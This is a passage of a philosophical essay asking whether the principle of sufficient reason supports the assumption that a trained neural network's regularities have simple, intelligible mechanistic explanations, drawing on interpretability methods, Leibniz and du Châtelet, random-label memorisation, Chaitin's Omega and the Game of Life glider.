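# Must a Neural Network's Behaviour Be Explained by Simpler Mechanisms?

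## What the demand for mechanistic explanation asks for

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the mechanisms inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon, which is the usual definition in the philosophy of science. In a mechanical clock, the entities are gears and a spring, and the phenomenon is the steady movement of the hands.

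Researchers in the field usually assume that when a trained network behaves in a regular way, simpler parts inside it account for the regularity, and that they can find those parts. A regularity is a stable pattern across many inputs, such as a chatbot's tendency to refuse requests for bomb recipes, rather than a single output, such as one refusal. Part of the assumption's appeal comes from the principle of sufficient reason, the old philosophical claim that everything has an explanation.

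### Networks, and the tools for opening them

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step (such as turning negative values into zero) and passes on a new list. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each input while the weights stay fixed. A unit that holds one activation is called a neuron.

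Engineers train a neural network's weights rather than choosing them by hand. They start with random values, then repeatedly feed in examples, measure the error in the output, and have an algorithm adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model trains on text, and its basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, compares training to growing something rather than designing it.

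Most language models are transformers. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. After layer ℓ the total is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ),

where h_0 encodes the input, and a_k and m_k are the contributions of the attention heads and the MLP in layer k. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out why this matters: because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can study them one at a time.

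A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. If the activations point further in one particular direction whenever the text is in French, that direction is a candidate for a "French" feature. Researchers look for directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. (The word is slippery. As Williams and colleagues note, people use "feature" both for the direction and for the property it stands for.)

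A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one computation. In the standard example, a small transformer uses two kinds of attention head to continue repeated text, such as predicting C after the sequence A B C A B. A "previous-token head" records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C now includes the information that B preceded it. At the second B, an "induction head" finds the position with that information and raises the probability of the token there, which is C.

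Two kinds of experiment test such a story. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and checks whether the behaviour degrades. If the model stops predicting C without the induction head, the head was necessary. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher could also run A B D A B and insert the induction head's output from that run into the first. If the prediction changes from C to D, that output carries the answer. Patching can also test sufficiency: the researcher overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input and checks whether the behaviour survives. But according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

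The last tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. It looks for a large dictionary of directions D and a mostly empty list of strengths z such that h ≈ Dz, and the usual training objective is to minimise

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. An activation of 1,000 numbers might be described by 32 active features from a dictionary of 8,000, and a person who sees one of them active only on French text will label it "French". The second term favours a short list of features whether or not the model itself computes with short lists. A short SAE description is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model works that way, so researchers follow it up with ablation or patching.

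### Everything known, and something missing

A person who has a network's weights can read every number, compute the output for any input, and repeat or alter any step. Yet *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Anthropic as writing in 2023 that, although it understood the mathematics exactly, "we don't understand why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see." *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) had made much the same point about networks that classify images or play Go. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the complaint still applies because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues, the parameters specify a computation but are not a statement of the regularities that the network has learned.

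For any input x, one can write down every multiplication and addition that leads to the output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this trace the "straightforward explanation". It exists for every network and every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. Hardly anyone finds it satisfying, but what is missing cannot be a cause, because each step in the trace produces the next. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, regard even a complete mathematical description of a language model as useless, by itself, for explaining what the model does in a given context. A trace also covers only one input, and even a million traces do not state what the runs have in common, which is what someone asking about a regularity wants to know.

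So the demand for a mechanistic explanation is a demand for more than a causal account. It bundles together four claims:

- The existence claim: every regularity in a model's behaviour has some sufficient reason.
- The component claim: that reason lies in the model's internal parts and their organisation.
- The simplicity claim: the explanation is simpler than the network it explains.
- The intelligibility claim: people can understand the explanation.

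A toy network shows how they come apart. It takes a whole number from 0 to 999 and outputs yes or no.

Suppose first that the network runs on a website, where it outputs yes nine times in ten. Its weights implement a test for even numbers, and nine in ten visitors happen to type even numbers. On another site, the same weights might output yes only half the time. The nine-in-ten pattern therefore has an explanation, but the network's components don't contain it.

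Now suppose that engineers train the network to reproduce every entry in a table of 1,000 coin flips, and that its weights take up about 1,000 bits, roughly the minimum needed. This time the reason does lie in the parts. But there are 2^1000 possible tables and fewer than 2^990 descriptions of 989 bits or less, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. For nearly every table, a complete account of the network's answers is therefore about as long as the network, and the simplicity claim fails.

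Finally, suppose a scrambling rule of the sort cryptographers use replaces the coin flips, and a larger network carries it out. The rule multiplies, keeps some of the digits, mixes, and repeats for twenty rounds. It fits in a few lines, far fewer than the weights would fill. But someone who has read those lines still can't see why 613 gives yes and 614 gives no without working through all the rounds. The explanation is therefore simple but not intelligible, on an ordinary reading of "understand".

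That last verdict depends on what understanding is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. Someone who knows the scrambling rule can predict every answer, and so might count as understanding the network. But anyone with the weights can also predict every answer, by running the network. If prediction were enough, there would be no puzzle about fully known networks. The intelligibility claim therefore requires something stronger, such as being able to say in advance what kinds of input will get what kinds of answer.

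Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can tell where by reflection alone. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect that simple explanations will be hard to find. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, although the game allows 255,168 different sequences of play. Go has no comparable rulebook, because any short list of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. A network that recognises objects has to store facts about the world, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns hold them, and these facts do not follow from a few principles. Lillicrap and Kording argue that temperature summarises a gas well, despite its astronomical number of atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose their history. They say neither is true of brain cells, and they expect trained networks to be hard to summarise for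 similar reasons. They concede that a compact language for describing trained networks may be found one day.

Lowering the standard of accuracy also makes the simplicity claim easier to satisfy. "It outputs yes about half the time" is a short description of the coin-flip network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim of the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." A claim that an explanation is simpler than the network means little unless it specifies how much of the network's behaviour the explanation has to reproduce.

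On intelligibility, they worry about what they call alien concepts, which matter to a model's computation but which no explanation could translate into human terms. They call the opposite conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak form is that people can understand most of it. They consider some version of the principle a precondition for the field's success, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for its truth.

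The following sections consider the four claims separately for each case, from a cellular automaton to a failure with consequences for safety, because evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for all four.

### Several ways to answer "why does it do that?"

Someone who accepts all four claims may still want a different sort of answer from the one a circuit gives. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation. For a cash register, the goal is addition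 (the order of the items must not change the total), the algorithm might be adding digit by digit with carries, and the implementation is gears or transistors.

Writers disagree about where interpretability belongs on this scale. Ku and colleagues list circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders under implementation, by analogy with neuroscience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware, which people already know, and place the explanations the field seeks at the algorithmic level. The second reading fits the puzzle better, because if circuits were only more implementation detail, it would be unclear why someone who already had the weights would learn anything by finding one.

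Four kinds of answer cut across the levels, and an older experiment on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, can illustrate them all. Ku and colleagues report that McCoy and colleagues asked the model to count the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but 17% of the time when the right answer was 29. Why did its accuracy differ so much?

One answer, by function, is that training shaped the model to predict probable text, so it does better when the correct output is probable. McCoy and colleagues derived that prediction from the training task without looking inside any model. An answer by general law is that the case fits a pattern they found across a range of models and tasks, in which accuracy rises with the probability of the correct output. An answer by training history is that "30" presumably occurs more often than "29" in the training data.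 An answer by parts would identify the attention heads and features that bias the count towards common numbers. The experiment did not include a search for these, and the other three answers are informative without them.

These distinctions apply beyond language models. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts the biologist Niko Tinbergen's scheme for studying animal behaviour, which separates questions about development, mechanism and function. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise places mechanistic interpretability alongside work that predicts behaviour from the problem a model learned to solve. Explaining a network by its training history is attractive because the explanation can be short even when a description of the network's parts would be long. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines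 of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. However, the code leaves out the training data, which supplies most of the information in the weights.

Explaining a network's behaviour by its parts is useful when other kinds of explanation fail. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this error, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the image did not explain why the model relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This discovery made the error easy to explain and to predict for new objects.

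Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's working definition of mechanistic interpretability, an explanation qualifies if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Model-level means that it concerns the network itself and not the larger product around it, which rules out explaining a chatbot by reading the reasoning it writes out. Ontic means that the entities in the explanation exist. An explanation in which the aether pushes a pen off a desk describes causal steps, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. Causal-mechanistic means that the explanation runs from cause to effect without gaps. "The atoms vibrate more and their average spacing grows" gives a mechanism for why a heated metal expands, while "metals expand when heated" only states a law. Falsifiable means that some result, say from a patching experiment, could show the explanation to be wrong.

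The definition makes the component claim part of the term's meaning, so a regularity due to a website's visitors or to the training data has no mechanistic explanation in this sense, even if it can be explained well in other ways. The full arithmetic trace seems to satisfy the definition, because it concerns the model, its weights and activations are real, it has no gaps, and anyone can check it by running the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject it for a separate reason, that it is neither concise nor illuminating, and they leave the question of what makes a valid explanation a good one to later work.

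## The principle of sufficient reason and what it supports

The principle of sufficient reason (PSR) is the claim that every fact has a reason why it is so and not otherwise. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz named the principle, though many scholars think Spinoza saw its importance first. If the PSR is true, then every regularity in a model's behaviour has a sufficient reason, which is the existence claim. For example, there is a sufficient reason why a chatbot habitually refuses requests for bomb recipes. Whether the PSR also supports the other three claims depends on which version of it one accepts and on what counts as a reason.

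### Versions of the principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) states the PSR formally as

∀x ∃y Ryx,

where Ryx means that y is the sufficient reason for x. In words, for every x there is a y that is the sufficient reason for x. Anyone who accepts this without restriction denies that there are brute facts, which are facts with no explanation at all. (A fact that nobody has managed to explain yet isn't thereby brute.) The encyclopedia's everyday example is a market seller who quotes three customers one, five and ten dollars a pound for the same cucumbers. The customers will assume that something accounts for the difference, even if it is only that she is running a psychological experiment. The unrestricted PSR extends that assumption to all facts, including the dull ones.

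Some versions of the PSR are restricted. The philosopher Alexander Pruss defends one that covers only contingent truths, meaning truths that could have been false. Others would limit it to surprising facts as opposed to merely unlikely ones, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle covers only apparent coincidences in mathematics. The existence claim is also a restricted PSR, since it concerns only regularities in the behaviour of models. A person can therefore accept it and reject the other versions, and an objection to the unrestricted principle may not refute it.

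The formula also leaves open what sort of relation R is. The encyclopedia entry *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Amijee, 2021) lists formulations in which Leibniz takes a sufficient reason to be a cause, and others in which he takes it to be a proof. Many recent philosophers use grounding instead. One fact grounds another if it makes it the case that the other obtains, as the molecular structure of a glass makes it fragile. In a neural network, the training data help cause the weights to have the values they do, while the weights and the architecture ground the fact that the network computes one function rather than another.

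Finally, a PSR can be factive or regulative. The factive version is the claim that everything has a reason, so a single brute fact would refute it. The regulative version is the rule that someone who meets a fact with no apparent explanation should keep looking for one. Because it is a rule and not a factual claim, no observation could refute it, but it also can't guarantee that the search will succeed. Leibniz's own position is open to dispute. Garcia Torres (2026), in *Leibniz on the PSR as a Regulative Principle of Rational Inquiry*, reads him as setting out which moves are permissible in rational inquiry, while also taking reality to be fully intelligible.

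### The case for it

Leibniz argued for the PSR in at least three ways. One starts from a thing's requisites, the conditions without which it could not exist. If a thing exists, all its requisites are in place, and Leibniz identifies the complete set with its sufficient reason. But this assumes that a thing's necessary conditions are always jointly sufficient for it, which a believer in brute facts will deny. Della Rocca (2023), in *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, tries to defend a Leibnizian argument against the charge that it begs the question, though he does not attribute this defence to Leibniz.

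Leibniz also argued from a theory of truth, on which a statement is true when the concept of its subject contains the concept of its predicate. This is plausible for "bachelors are unmarried", but Leibniz also applied it to "Caesar crossed the Rubicon", and few philosophers now follow him. His third argument is inductive. People have found reasons for a great many facts and have never found a fact that they knew to have none. This argument is the closest to how a working scientist might defend the principle. It is weaker than it looks, though, because a search can fail even when a reason exists, and so it is hard to say what would show that a fact has no reason.

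In a physics textbook of 1740, Émilie du Châtelet argued for the principle of sufficient reason from what everyone takes for granted. She is certain that her room is as she left it, because nobody has been in since. If things could happen for no reason, the contents might have become disordered without anyone entering. In another example, she replaces a stone ball in one pan of a balance with a lead one, sees that the balance does not move, and concludes that the two balls weigh the same. She could not conclude this if one ball's weight might change at that moment for no reason. Interpretability researchers reason in the same way when they remove an attention head, see a behaviour disappear, and infer that the head was necessary for it.

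Such inferences may not need a principle without exceptions. If uncaused changes were very rare rather than impossible, du Châtelet could still be confident, though not certain, about her furniture, and a researcher could still trust an ablation that gave the same result a hundred times. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes her argument as promising for the regulative version of the principle, rather than the factive one.

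*PSR* (2010), Michael Della Rocca's best-known defence of the principle, also begins with a balance. It collects what he calls explicability arguments, which reject a possible state of affairs because nothing could explain it. If equal weights hang from the two arms of a sound balance, people infer that neither arm will drop, since there would be no reason for one to drop rather than the other. Similarly, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person splitting into two equally good successors. Many philosophers deny that the original person is identical to the one on the left, because nothing would explain why it was that one and not the other. Della Rocca then asks why inexplicability should count against a tilting balance but not against a thing that exists for no reason. An opponent has to draw a line between these cases. Della Rocca argues that nobody has drawn a principled one, and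 that an arbitrary line would just assume that some things need no reason.

The argument shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the matter. An opponent can reply that we deny the balance would tilt because we have a well-tested theory of balances, and that we have no comparable theory of what exists in general. That difference might be a principled reason to demand an explanation in one case and not the other. Even if this reply fails, the argument doesn't show what the explanations are like.

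Fatema Amijee argues for a commitment to the PSR without arguing that it is true. Kappes (2023) sets out her reasoning in *Fundamentality and Rationally Open-Ended Endeavours*. To inquire into why a fact obtains is to seek to explain it. Seeking to explain a fact requires intending to explain it, and a person who rationally intends to do something believes that she can do it. So the inquirer must believe that she can explain the fact, and hence that it has an explanation. Amijee adds that we ought to engage in this kind of inquiry and that we may inquire into any fact, so we ought to be committed to the PSR until we discover a brute fact.

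Kappes rejects the step from intending to believing. Biologists once searched Ball's Pyramid, a rock in the sea, for a stick insect known as the tree lobster, without being certain that any survived there. A surgeon can do everything possible for a patient whose injuries may prove too grave. Neither is irrational. These cases better fit the weaker principle that a person's beliefs must be compatible with her succeeding. This seems right for interpretability too, since a researcher can spend a year looking for a circuit while thinking there is at most an even chance that it exists.

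### The case against it

David Hume attacked a narrower maxim, that whatever begins to exist must have a cause. In *Why a cause is always necessary*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he observes that philosophers assume the maxim without proof, and he finds no mark of "intuitive certainty" in it. He argues that the idea of a thing is distinct from the idea of its cause, so we can conceive of the thing coming into existence without conceiving of any cause, and no contradiction results. If he is right, logic alone cannot establish the maxim, but it doesn't follow that anything has ever begun without a cause. His argument also doesn't refute the regulative version, because a rule for inquiry need not be a conceptual truth.

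Peter van Inwagen and Jonathan Bennett developed a more ambitious objection. Pruss (2009), in *Modal Fatalism*, calls van Inwagen's version "influential and elegant". It aims to show that if the PSR is true, nothing could have been otherwise. Amijee (2020), in *Principle of Sufficient Reason*, a handbook chapter, gives the reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. Let C be the conjunction of all contingent facts, that is, of everything that is the case but might not have been.
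2. By the PSR, some fact p explains C.
3. Suppose that p is contingent. Then p is one of the conjuncts of C, so in explaining C it helps to explain itself, which is circular.
4. So p is necessary.
5. A full explanation necessitates what it explains. Since p could not have failed to hold, neither could C.
6. So the facts in C were not contingent after all, and every truth is a necessary truth.

Most people find this conclusion unacceptable, although Spinoza is usually read as embracing it. Philosophers who want to keep the PSR have attacked nearly every step. In *The Paradox of Sufficient Reason*, Levey (2016) suggests that C may not exist, because any attempt to collect all the contingent truths produces further ones. *The Principle of Sufficient Reason Defended* (2016) reaches the same result from Cantor's theorem, by which a set always has more subsets than members. Others accept C but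 say that its conjuncts together explain it. Kris McDaniel has answered them with a version of the argument that requires an explanation of the contingent facts collectively, without forming their conjunction. Pruss and Amijee reject step 5 and hold that necessary facts can explain contingent ones without making them necessary. Pruss's example is a God who has necessary reasons for creating this world but remains free to act otherwise.

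This objection does not affect the existence claim, whichever reply succeeds. The claim requires a reason for only one contingent fact at a time, such as a model's tendency to refuse, and another contingent fact, such as the values of the model's weights, can be that reason. Van Inwagen's dilemma arises only for someone who wants a single explanation of all contingent facts.

A different problem appears when one keeps asking why. The model refuses because of its weights, the weights result from training, and the training resulted from decisions at a company. There seem to be only three possibilities: the chain ends in a brute fact, it goes on for ever, or it ends in a fact that explains itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the Agrippan trilemma. A brute fact contradicts the PSR. An endless chain explains each link by the one before, but seems to leave open why there is a chain at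 all. A self-explaining fact is hard to distinguish from a brute one. Spinoza accepted an endless chain of finite causes, but held that the whole chain depends on a being that exists by its own nature.

Shamik Dasgupta offers a view that avoids all three. A mathematician who doesn't prove the definition of a triangle has left nothing out, because definitions are not apt for proof. Dasgupta thinks that some facts are likewise not apt for explanation. If asked why water is essentially H₂O, we can only say that this is what water is. He calls such facts autonomous and all others substantive, and his version of the PSR says that every substantive fact has a ground consisting of autonomous facts. Chains of explanation then end in facts that lack an explanation but are not brute, because the question "why?" does not legitimately arise for them. Amijee points out that this does not avoid van Inwagen's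 conclusion, since Dasgupta's autonomous facts are facts about essences, which philosophers generally regard as necessary, and he accepts that grounds necessitate what they ground. The distinction is also open to abuse, because any fact that resists explanation could be labelled "not apt" for it, so Dasgupta's principle is only as strong as the test for telling autonomous facts from substantive ones.

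Della Rocca thinks that restrictions like this one are unstable. Walters reconstructs his argument in *Is There Reason to Believe the Principle of Sufficient Reason?* The relation between Spinoza and the cat he loves depends on Spinoza and the cat. That dependence is itself a relation, so it must depend on something too, and so on without end. Della Rocca concludes that there are no relations or distinctions, only undifferentiated being. Walters objects that a reason for a belief is a relation between some consideration and a believer, so if Della Rocca is right, nobody can have a reason to believe the PSR. Della Rocca's conclusion would also be a problem for anyone hoping to base mechanistic interpretability on an unrestricted PSR, because a world without distinctions contains no parts and therefore no mechanisms.

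### From the principle to simpler parts

Suppose, despite these difficulties, that the PSR is true. The argument from it to the assumption behind mechanistic interpretability would have to go something like this:

1. Every fact has a sufficient reason.
2. It is a fact that network N shows regularity B.
3. So B has a sufficient reason. (The existence claim.)
4. That reason lies in N's internal parts and their organisation. (The component claim.)
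5. The explanation in terms of those parts is simpler than N. (The simplicity claim.)
6. People can understand that explanation. (The intelligibility claim.)

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but the PSR contributes nothing to the argument after that. It places no limits on where a reason is located, how long it takes to state or who can follow it.

For trained networks, line 3 hardly needs the PSR. The output for a given input follows from the weights by arithmetic. The weights follow from the training data, the training procedure and the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. (On some hardware they also depend on the order in which the chips added numbers together.) A pattern across many inputs follows from the weights and a specification of the inputs. All of this would hold even if every weight mattered equally and no group of weights did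 anything describable. One might still think it a brute fact that deep learning succeeds as widely as it does, but that is a claim about training in general, and the behaviour of any particular network would still be fully determined.

Two older uses of the PSR come closer to line 4. Leibniz invoked it against "bare faculties", powers that a thing supposedly has even though nothing about the thing accounts for them. By this standard, saying that a model has a disposition to refuse dangerous requests does not explain why it refuses them. Something about the model has to underlie the disposition. Some scholars also find in Spinoza an argument that a cause with several effects must have several parts, which contribute to different effects. If one simple cause had two different effects, nothing would explain the difference between them, since the same cause would fully explain each.

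Spinoza's argument has a gap when applied to a network, because the inputs differ as well as the outputs, and the difference in inputs may explain the difference in outputs. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only establish that the network has parts, which was already known because the weights are parts. A list of several billion weights and their connections meets both Leibniz's and Spinoza's requirements, but it is exactly as complicated as the network.

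A recent debate about the PSR itself shows that even less than this can satisfy it. If everything has an explanation, then the fact that everything has an explanation must have one too. Builes, in *Humean Rationalism*, proposes that the instances of a general fact can explain it. All humans are shorter than nine feet because this one is, that one is, and so on, and because there are no other humans. In the same way, the PSR would be true because the first fact has an explanation, the second has one, and so on, with no deeper reason why everything has an explanation. Builes calls this view Humean because it resembles the idea that laws of nature merely summarise what happens.

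If instances can explain a generalisation, then a complete set of arithmetic traces, one for each input, explains any regularity in a network's behaviour. Most people will feel that this misses the point. Amijee similarly complains that grounding lets one answer "why is there something rather than nothing?" by pointing at a table. She takes this as a sign that the early modern rationalists may have meant something closer to a causal explanation. But a causal reading doesn't imply that the network has simple parts either, because the training run counts as a cause. People who ask for an explanation of a regularity want to know what the instances have in common. Whether they have anything in common that is shorter to state than the instances themselves depends on the network.

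### A network that memorised random labels

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed how far a network can be from having such an account. They took a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships, replaced every label with a random one, and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the result. The networks learned the training set almost perfectly, and one with about 1.6 million weights reached 100%. On new photographs they did no better than chance, about 10%. The network with 1.6 million weights was right on more than 85% of new photographs when it was trained on the true labels.

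A label chosen at random from ten carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, so the whole list carries

50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits.

The counting argument used above for a table of coin flips also applies here. There are 10^50,000 possible lists and far fewer short descriptions. Even with the photographs given, fewer than one list in 10^499 has a description at least 1% shorter than the list itself. So for almost every list, any account that reproduces all the network's answers on the training set needs about 166,000 bits.

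The existence claim holds. The network classifies photograph 31,207 as a frog because the training data paired it with "frog" and training adjusted the weights until the output matched. The component claim also holds, since the weights now store the labels. The simplicity claim depends on what "simpler" means. At 32 bits each, the network's 1.6 million weights take up more than 50 million bits, so a list of its answers is some 300 times shorter than the network. If "simpler than the network" meant only "fewer bits than the weights", this list would count as an explanation, even though it only restates the behaviour and omits how the network tells one photograph from another. A useful simplicity claim must also require the explanation to be shorter than the behaviour it covers, which is impossible in this case.

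Lists that only look random are an exception. Researchers usually generate random labels with a short program that turns a starting number into a long, irregular sequence. The program and starting number together determine all 50,000 labels and take far fewer bits than the list. They completely explain where the labels came from, but training gives the network no practical way to recover the program. The network therefore has to store the labels case by case, and an investigator who looked only at the weights would find no trace of the program.

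The network also shows one regularity that is easy to explain. It gets every training label right because it had enough capacity to store them and training kept reducing the error until none was left. This explanation by training history would be the same for any other list of labels, so it can't explain why the network gives these particular answers.

Leibniz was aware that having a rule is different from having a simple one. In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686, he remarks that some curve can be found to fit any set of dots that a person scatters at random on paper, and that when a rule is extremely complicated, people take whatever follows it to be irregular. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whose work Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite on the connection between understanding and compression, later showed that pure mathematics contains irregularity of this kind. Chaitin considered the probability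 Ω that a computer program eventually stops, if coin flips choose its bits:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p that stop and |p| is the length of p in bits. (No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum below 1.) Each binary digit of Ω is either 0 or 1, as a matter of mathematical fact. But anyone who had the first n digits could work out, for every program of up to n bits, whether it stops. No general method can settle that question, and it follows that no program much shorter than n bits can produce those n digits. For the same reason, a system of axioms that takes N bits to state can determine at most about N digits of Ω, plus a constant. Beyond that point, the only way to get further digits out of the axioms is to put in about as much information as one gets out. Chaitin concluded that such digits are true for no simpler reason.

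That contradicts Leibniz's belief that every necessary truth has a finite demonstration from definitions. Each digit of Ω still depends on which programs stop, so it is not a brute fact in the strict sense. Ω is thus a second case in which a reason exists but is no simpler than what it explains, and this time the limit has been proved.

The simplicity claim gets some support from the fact that networks in practical use are not trained on noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that training data inherit structure from the natural world, and that a model generalises to the extent that it captures that structure. A network that is right on 85% of photographs it has never seen must have learned something that the photographs share, whereas the random-label network had nothing of the kind to learn. Success on new inputs is therefore evidence that part of a network's behaviour can be described more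 briefly than by listing every case. It is not evidence of a neat mechanism, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, a model may also memorise some answers or rely on a bag of faulty heuristics. The evidence for a shorter description comes from testing the network, and no version of the PSR could have provided it, because the PSR applies equally to the network trained on true labels and the one trained on noise.

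### Whether reasons must be accessible to people

The intelligibility claim has a forerunner in the history of the PSR. Leibniz thought that everything has a sufficient reason but that "most of the time these reasons cannot be known to us". He required only that someone who knew enough could give the reason. For Du Châtelet, by contrast, a sufficient reason is one that satisfies us and makes us understand why a thing is what it is.

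Some commentators think her balance argument requires this. Suppose everything has a reason, but people can never discover some of those reasons. Then a hidden influence might be holding the balance level even though the balls differ in weight, and she could not be certain that they weigh the same. The PSR can give her certainty only if people can discover the reasons, at least in principle.

Du Châtelet, unlike Leibniz, requires a sufficient reason to be one that people can grasp, but she does not require it to be ultimate. In Amijee's example, most people who ask why the sky is blue will be satisfied to hear that molecules in the atmosphere scatter light. Leibniz would not count that as a sufficient reason, because he thinks a sufficient reason is ultimate and found only in God. Interpretability researchers side with du Châtelet here, since they want an account that people can grasp and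 are content for it to stop at the weights or the training data. But her standard makes what counts as a reason depend partly on human psychology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of why the world should be understandable to any particular kind of creature. A benevolent creator might have arranged it that way, but without one the assumption needs some other support.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a modern relative of du Châtelet's version. They conjecture that people can understand everything important about how certain intelligent systems behave, or most of it in the weak form. The conjecture covers only systems that have "implicit explanatory knowledge" and fall within a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The first condition seems to exclude the random-label network, which has learned nothing general, so that network is no counterexample.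 The understanding may also take a long time and require memory aids, other tools and good teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to later work to define explanatory complexity classes and determine which systems belong to the same one as people.

The threat to the principle comes from alien concepts. If people understand every concept a machine uses, they can in principle follow everything it does. If they don't, some of the unfamiliar concepts may only need a good translation or some study, as a chess novice needs to learn what a pin is. Alien concepts are the ones that people still couldn't understand. A few unimportant ones would do no harm. But if alien concepts were central to a model's computation, people could not understand the model's behaviour, even though it had a complete explanation in terms of the model's parts, and even if that explanation was short.

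Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for the principle, but they offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. A universal computer can simulate any other computer, and perhaps some minds are universal in a similar sense and can understand any mind of the same class. Simulating a computation, however, does not provide the understanding that people lack. A person with pencil and paper can already simulate a language model, one multiplication at a time, and would end up with the same arithmetic trace that people already found unsatisfying. The analogy would help only if someone had a result about understanding what a computation does, and nobody has one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call on complexity theorists and philosophers to prove or refute the principle. They say that a convincing refutation of even the weak form should make mechanistic interpretability researchers consider working on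 something else.

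## Gliders in the Game of Life: explanation by parts and by patterns

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that all follow one short rule. It learns nothing, but like a neural network it hides nothing either: anyone can read its complete state and compute what happens next. The mathematician John Conway invented it, and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced it to the public. Each cell of an endless checkerboard is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every tick of a clock, all cells update at once:

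- A living cell with two or three living neighbours stays alive.
- A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours becomes alive.

A cell's next state depends only on its current state and its number of living neighbours (0 to 8), so 2 × 9 = 18 yes-or-no entries specify the whole rule.

### One correlation, two explanations

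The best-known pattern in Life is the glider, which has five living cells. Here it is over four ticks, with # for a living cell:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At tick 0, the top cell and the bottom-left cell have one living neighbour each, so they die. The other three have two or three, so they survive. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours and come alive: the one just above the bottom-left cell and the one just below the middle of the bottom row. Repeating the procedure gives the remaining grids. At tick 4 the original shape is back, one cell further right and one further down, and in empty space it repeats this movement for ever. The glider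 contains only one of its five original cells at tick 4 and none of them at tick 8.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, uses a case like the following in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). In this hypothetical version, a model fills a large grid at random, with one cell in ten alive, runs Life on it, and outputs the states of two cells, A and B. B is 25 diagonal steps below and to the right of A. Each is alive on about one tick in a thousand. If they were independent, "A alive, then B alive 100 ticks later" would happen about once in a million ticks. It actually happens about once in ten thousand, and this excess needs an explanation.

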